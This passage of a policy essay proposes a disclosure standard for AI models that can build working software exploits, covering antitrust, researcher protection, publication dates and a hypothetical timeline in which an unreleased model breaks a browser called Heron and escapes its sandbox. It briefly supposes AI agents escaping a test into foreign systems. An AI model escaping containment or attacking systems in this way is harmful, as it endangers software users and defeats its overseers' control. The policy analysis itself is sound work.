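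Sharing between AI developers raises a separate antitrust problem. If rivals tell each other what their unreleased models can do and then all delay release, a prosecutor could suspect them of agreeing not to compete. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC assured companies that sharing cyber threat information would not usually raise antitrust issues. Test results on an unreleased model are more commercially sensitive, so developers would need a new statement of what they may exchange.

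Independent researchers need protection too. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from disclose.io, found that none of the ten bills it examined shields people who use AI models for good-faith security research. The bills place duties on developers, but phrases such as Michigan's "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" could still deter researchers.

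Protection should cover only the act of reporting. If a notice also shielded a company from claims over what its model later did, the company could report a danger, release the model anyway and leave victims without a remedy. The 2024 proposal would balance protection with penalties for missing or inaccurate reports.

### When the public should hear

Nobody can patch a capability, so a rule that delays public disclosure until the danger has passed could delay it forever. The 2024 proposal aims to give defenders as much time as possible before publication. It also needs a fixed publication date, for the same reason that software vendors once needed a deadline.

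*Policy Pulse* reported in June 2026 that the US government had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models, while AISI in Britain continued to publish. CAISI later published results on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, so the instruction either did not cover every model or did not last. American software makers may still have learned more about American models from AISI than from CAISI.

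A standard could set different publication dates for different details. At a fixed time, the developer would publish a notice saying that the capability exists, how the developer tested it and what outside testers found, but it could keep the prompts and tools that produced the result private for longer. If an open-weight model with the same capability appeared before then, the developer should publish the notice immediately, because secrecy would then protect hardly anyone.

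### Voluntary channels and pending work

Leading AI companies can already exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In 2024 it was unclear how much its members would use it to share test results, because they feared losing trade secrets and did not know what antitrust law allowed. Companies outside the forum might not share through it. The forum is a natural route for warning other large developers, but a browser maker that trains no models would have to be warned another way.

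On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. None of these requires companies to warn software makers, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. But if a company had promised in writing to warn them, an auditor could check whether it had done so.

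Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A government is unlikely to use such a channel to describe its companies' best models to a rival. It might use the channel to report that criminals have stolen a model, or that AI agents have got out of a test and into foreign systems, because the other side could otherwise suspect a deliberate attack.

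*Policy Pulse* also reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director was building a framework for disclosing sensitive dual-use findings generated by AI. The newsletter gave no details, and the White House order does not assign the task. The framework will probably be voluntary, since the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in August that the administration had tried to avoid making the order regulatory, according to CyberScoop (2026). If "findings" covers only individual flaws, the framework will duplicate work that Gold Eagle already does.

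Other work in late 2026 might supply parts of a standard. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds sent a letter urging the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes the results of a workshop that NIST published in November. The more than 400 participants recommended common formats for reporting AI incidents and consistent terms for classifying them. But the senators' letter imposes no requirements, and the workshop dealt with incidents rather than capabilities that have not yet caused harm.

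### A test on Heron, day by day

Suppose a standard takes effect in 2027. It applies when an AI model builds a working exploit for a current, widely used product without human help. The developer must send a first notice within 72 hours and a full report within 14 days. CISA coordinates and CAISI does the testing, because neither agency breaks into foreign computers. The public must be told within 45 days, and at least 30 days before general release.

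On 1 March 2027, an AI company tests an unreleased model on Heron, the hypothetical browser. The model uses two unknown flaws to take over the browser and escape its sandbox.

| Day | Step | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (1 March) | The test succeeds, and the company restricts access to the model | Its testers, security staff and managers |
| 1 (2 March) | A second team repeats the attack on the public version of Heron | Heron's maker receives both flaws and the exploit, and learns that a model wrote it |
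| 3 (4 March) | The first notice is due | CISA and CAISI learn what the model did, under what conditions, and who can use it |
| 10 (11 March) | CAISI finishes its own tests | CISA learns that the model can also break into a second browser; that browser's maker receives the flaw |
| 14 (15 March) | The full report is due, and CISA rates the case "Act" | The National Cyber Director and the agencies responsible for banks, hospitals and power |
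| 15 (16 March) | Supervised access to the model begins | Other browser and operating system makers can search their own code; companies that build on Heron receive its patch |
| 18 (19 March) | CISA warns other AI developers | They learn that the ability exists and that they should test for it, but not how to produce it |
| 21 (22 March) | Heron's maker and the companies that build on its code release the fix together | Users receive an update, and the two flaws get CVE records |
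| 30 (31 March) | CISA sends advice to infrastructure operators and allied governments | They learn that they should install browser updates within days |
| 45 (15 April) | The company publishes its notice | Everyone learns the model's name, the test conditions and CAISI's findings |
| 51 (21 April) | The waiting period after the patch ends | Everyone can read the technical details of the two Heron flaws |
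| 75 (15 May) | General release may begin | Customers can use the model with its safeguards |

The developer tells Heron's maker about the flaws before it tells the government, because only the maker can write the fix and because no agency can then keep the flaws secret for its own use. CISA never receives the exploit and relies instead on CAISI, which has run the model and seen the result.

The staging also limits the damage from a mistake. If the model had beaten only a copy of Heron with some protections missing, as Astra did at first with another browser, the company could tell Heron's maker about any remaining flaws and withdraw the notice. If CAISI found the mistake on day 10, only Heron's maker and two agencies would have received the false alarm.

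Other makers of browsers and operating systems would get 60 days with the model before its release. With Astra, they had two days' public notice of what the model had done. The developer would have to wait 75 days from discovery to release, compared with 28 for Astra. Some of that wait would overlap with training and safety work the model needed anyway, but the rest would be a noticeable delay for a company in a close race.

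Events could disrupt the schedule. Under its plan for critical flaws, OpenAI would revisit the timeline if attackers use a flaw, if news of it leaks, if a public patch reveals it, or if slow repairs put users at greater risk. Suppose attackers begin to use one of the Heron flaws on day 12. Heron's maker should warn users at once, but the capability notice can keep its date unless the attackers appear to have a similar model. If thieves copy the model's weights on day 12, CISA should warn every software maker that day and the public soon afterwards, because defenders no longer have a head start.

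### Objections

A central store of flaws would attract thieves, as critics of Gold Eagle have said. A store of capability notices would be a less valuable target if it held no exploits. It would also be much smaller, receiving perhaps 1,000 notices a year at most, while Gold Eagle is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. A thief who read the notices would still learn which models were worth stealing and how well their developers protected them. The coordinator should therefore store the descriptions of safeguards separately from the rest of each notice and delete them when they are out of date.

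If a company must disclose a dangerous capability only once it knows about it, the company has an incentive not to look. The standard can reduce this incentive by requiring tests at fixed points, such as before staff use a model widely and before release, and by treating a missing test as a failure to rule the danger out. A company could still run a weak test, for example by giving the model an hour and one attempt when an attacker would give it a week and a thousand attempts. The notice should therefore state how much time and how many attempts the model was given, and governments need their own testers. These testers could also test models for small developers, which may not be able to afford thorough tests.

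Thresholds also become outdated quickly. If the length of task that models can handle keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the leading models would cross a threshold set at twice the current best level in under five months. Open-weight models, which are four to seven months behind, would cross it within about a year, and officials would then be reading notices about abilities that anyone could download. A threshold based on breaking into current software lasts longer because the software also improves. Officials should still review it every six months and drop the disclosure duty for any ability that open-weight models already have.

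Secrecy can hide an agency's mistakes as well as a developer's methods. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists suggests could catch errors in the classified benchmark, but they would report to cleared officials, so outsiders would be no better informed. Public dates are more useful for outside scrutiny. The coordinator could also publish yearly counts of notices received, models confirmed as dangerous and days taken to warn vendors, none of which would help an attacker.

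The hardest problem is a developer that doesn't participate in the standard. American law can apply to any company that sells models to Americans, but it has little power over a foreign laboratory that posts its weights online for free. Testers can examine such a model only after its release. For now the standard would work reasonably well without these developers, because the strongest models come from companies that already share some information with governments, and software makers can use those companies' notices to anticipate what open models will do a few months later. If the strongest model came from a laboratory outside the system, software makers would get their first warning when it was released, and they could prepare for that only by fixing flaws faster in general.

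A standard could also put the companies that follow it at a disadvantage, since a rival that ignores it can release a model 75 days after a discovery, or much sooner, without warning anyone. Early access to government testers and legal protection partly offset this. Large customers could help further by refusing to buy models whose developers do not give notice. The US government, which buys a great deal of software, could do this without new licensing power.
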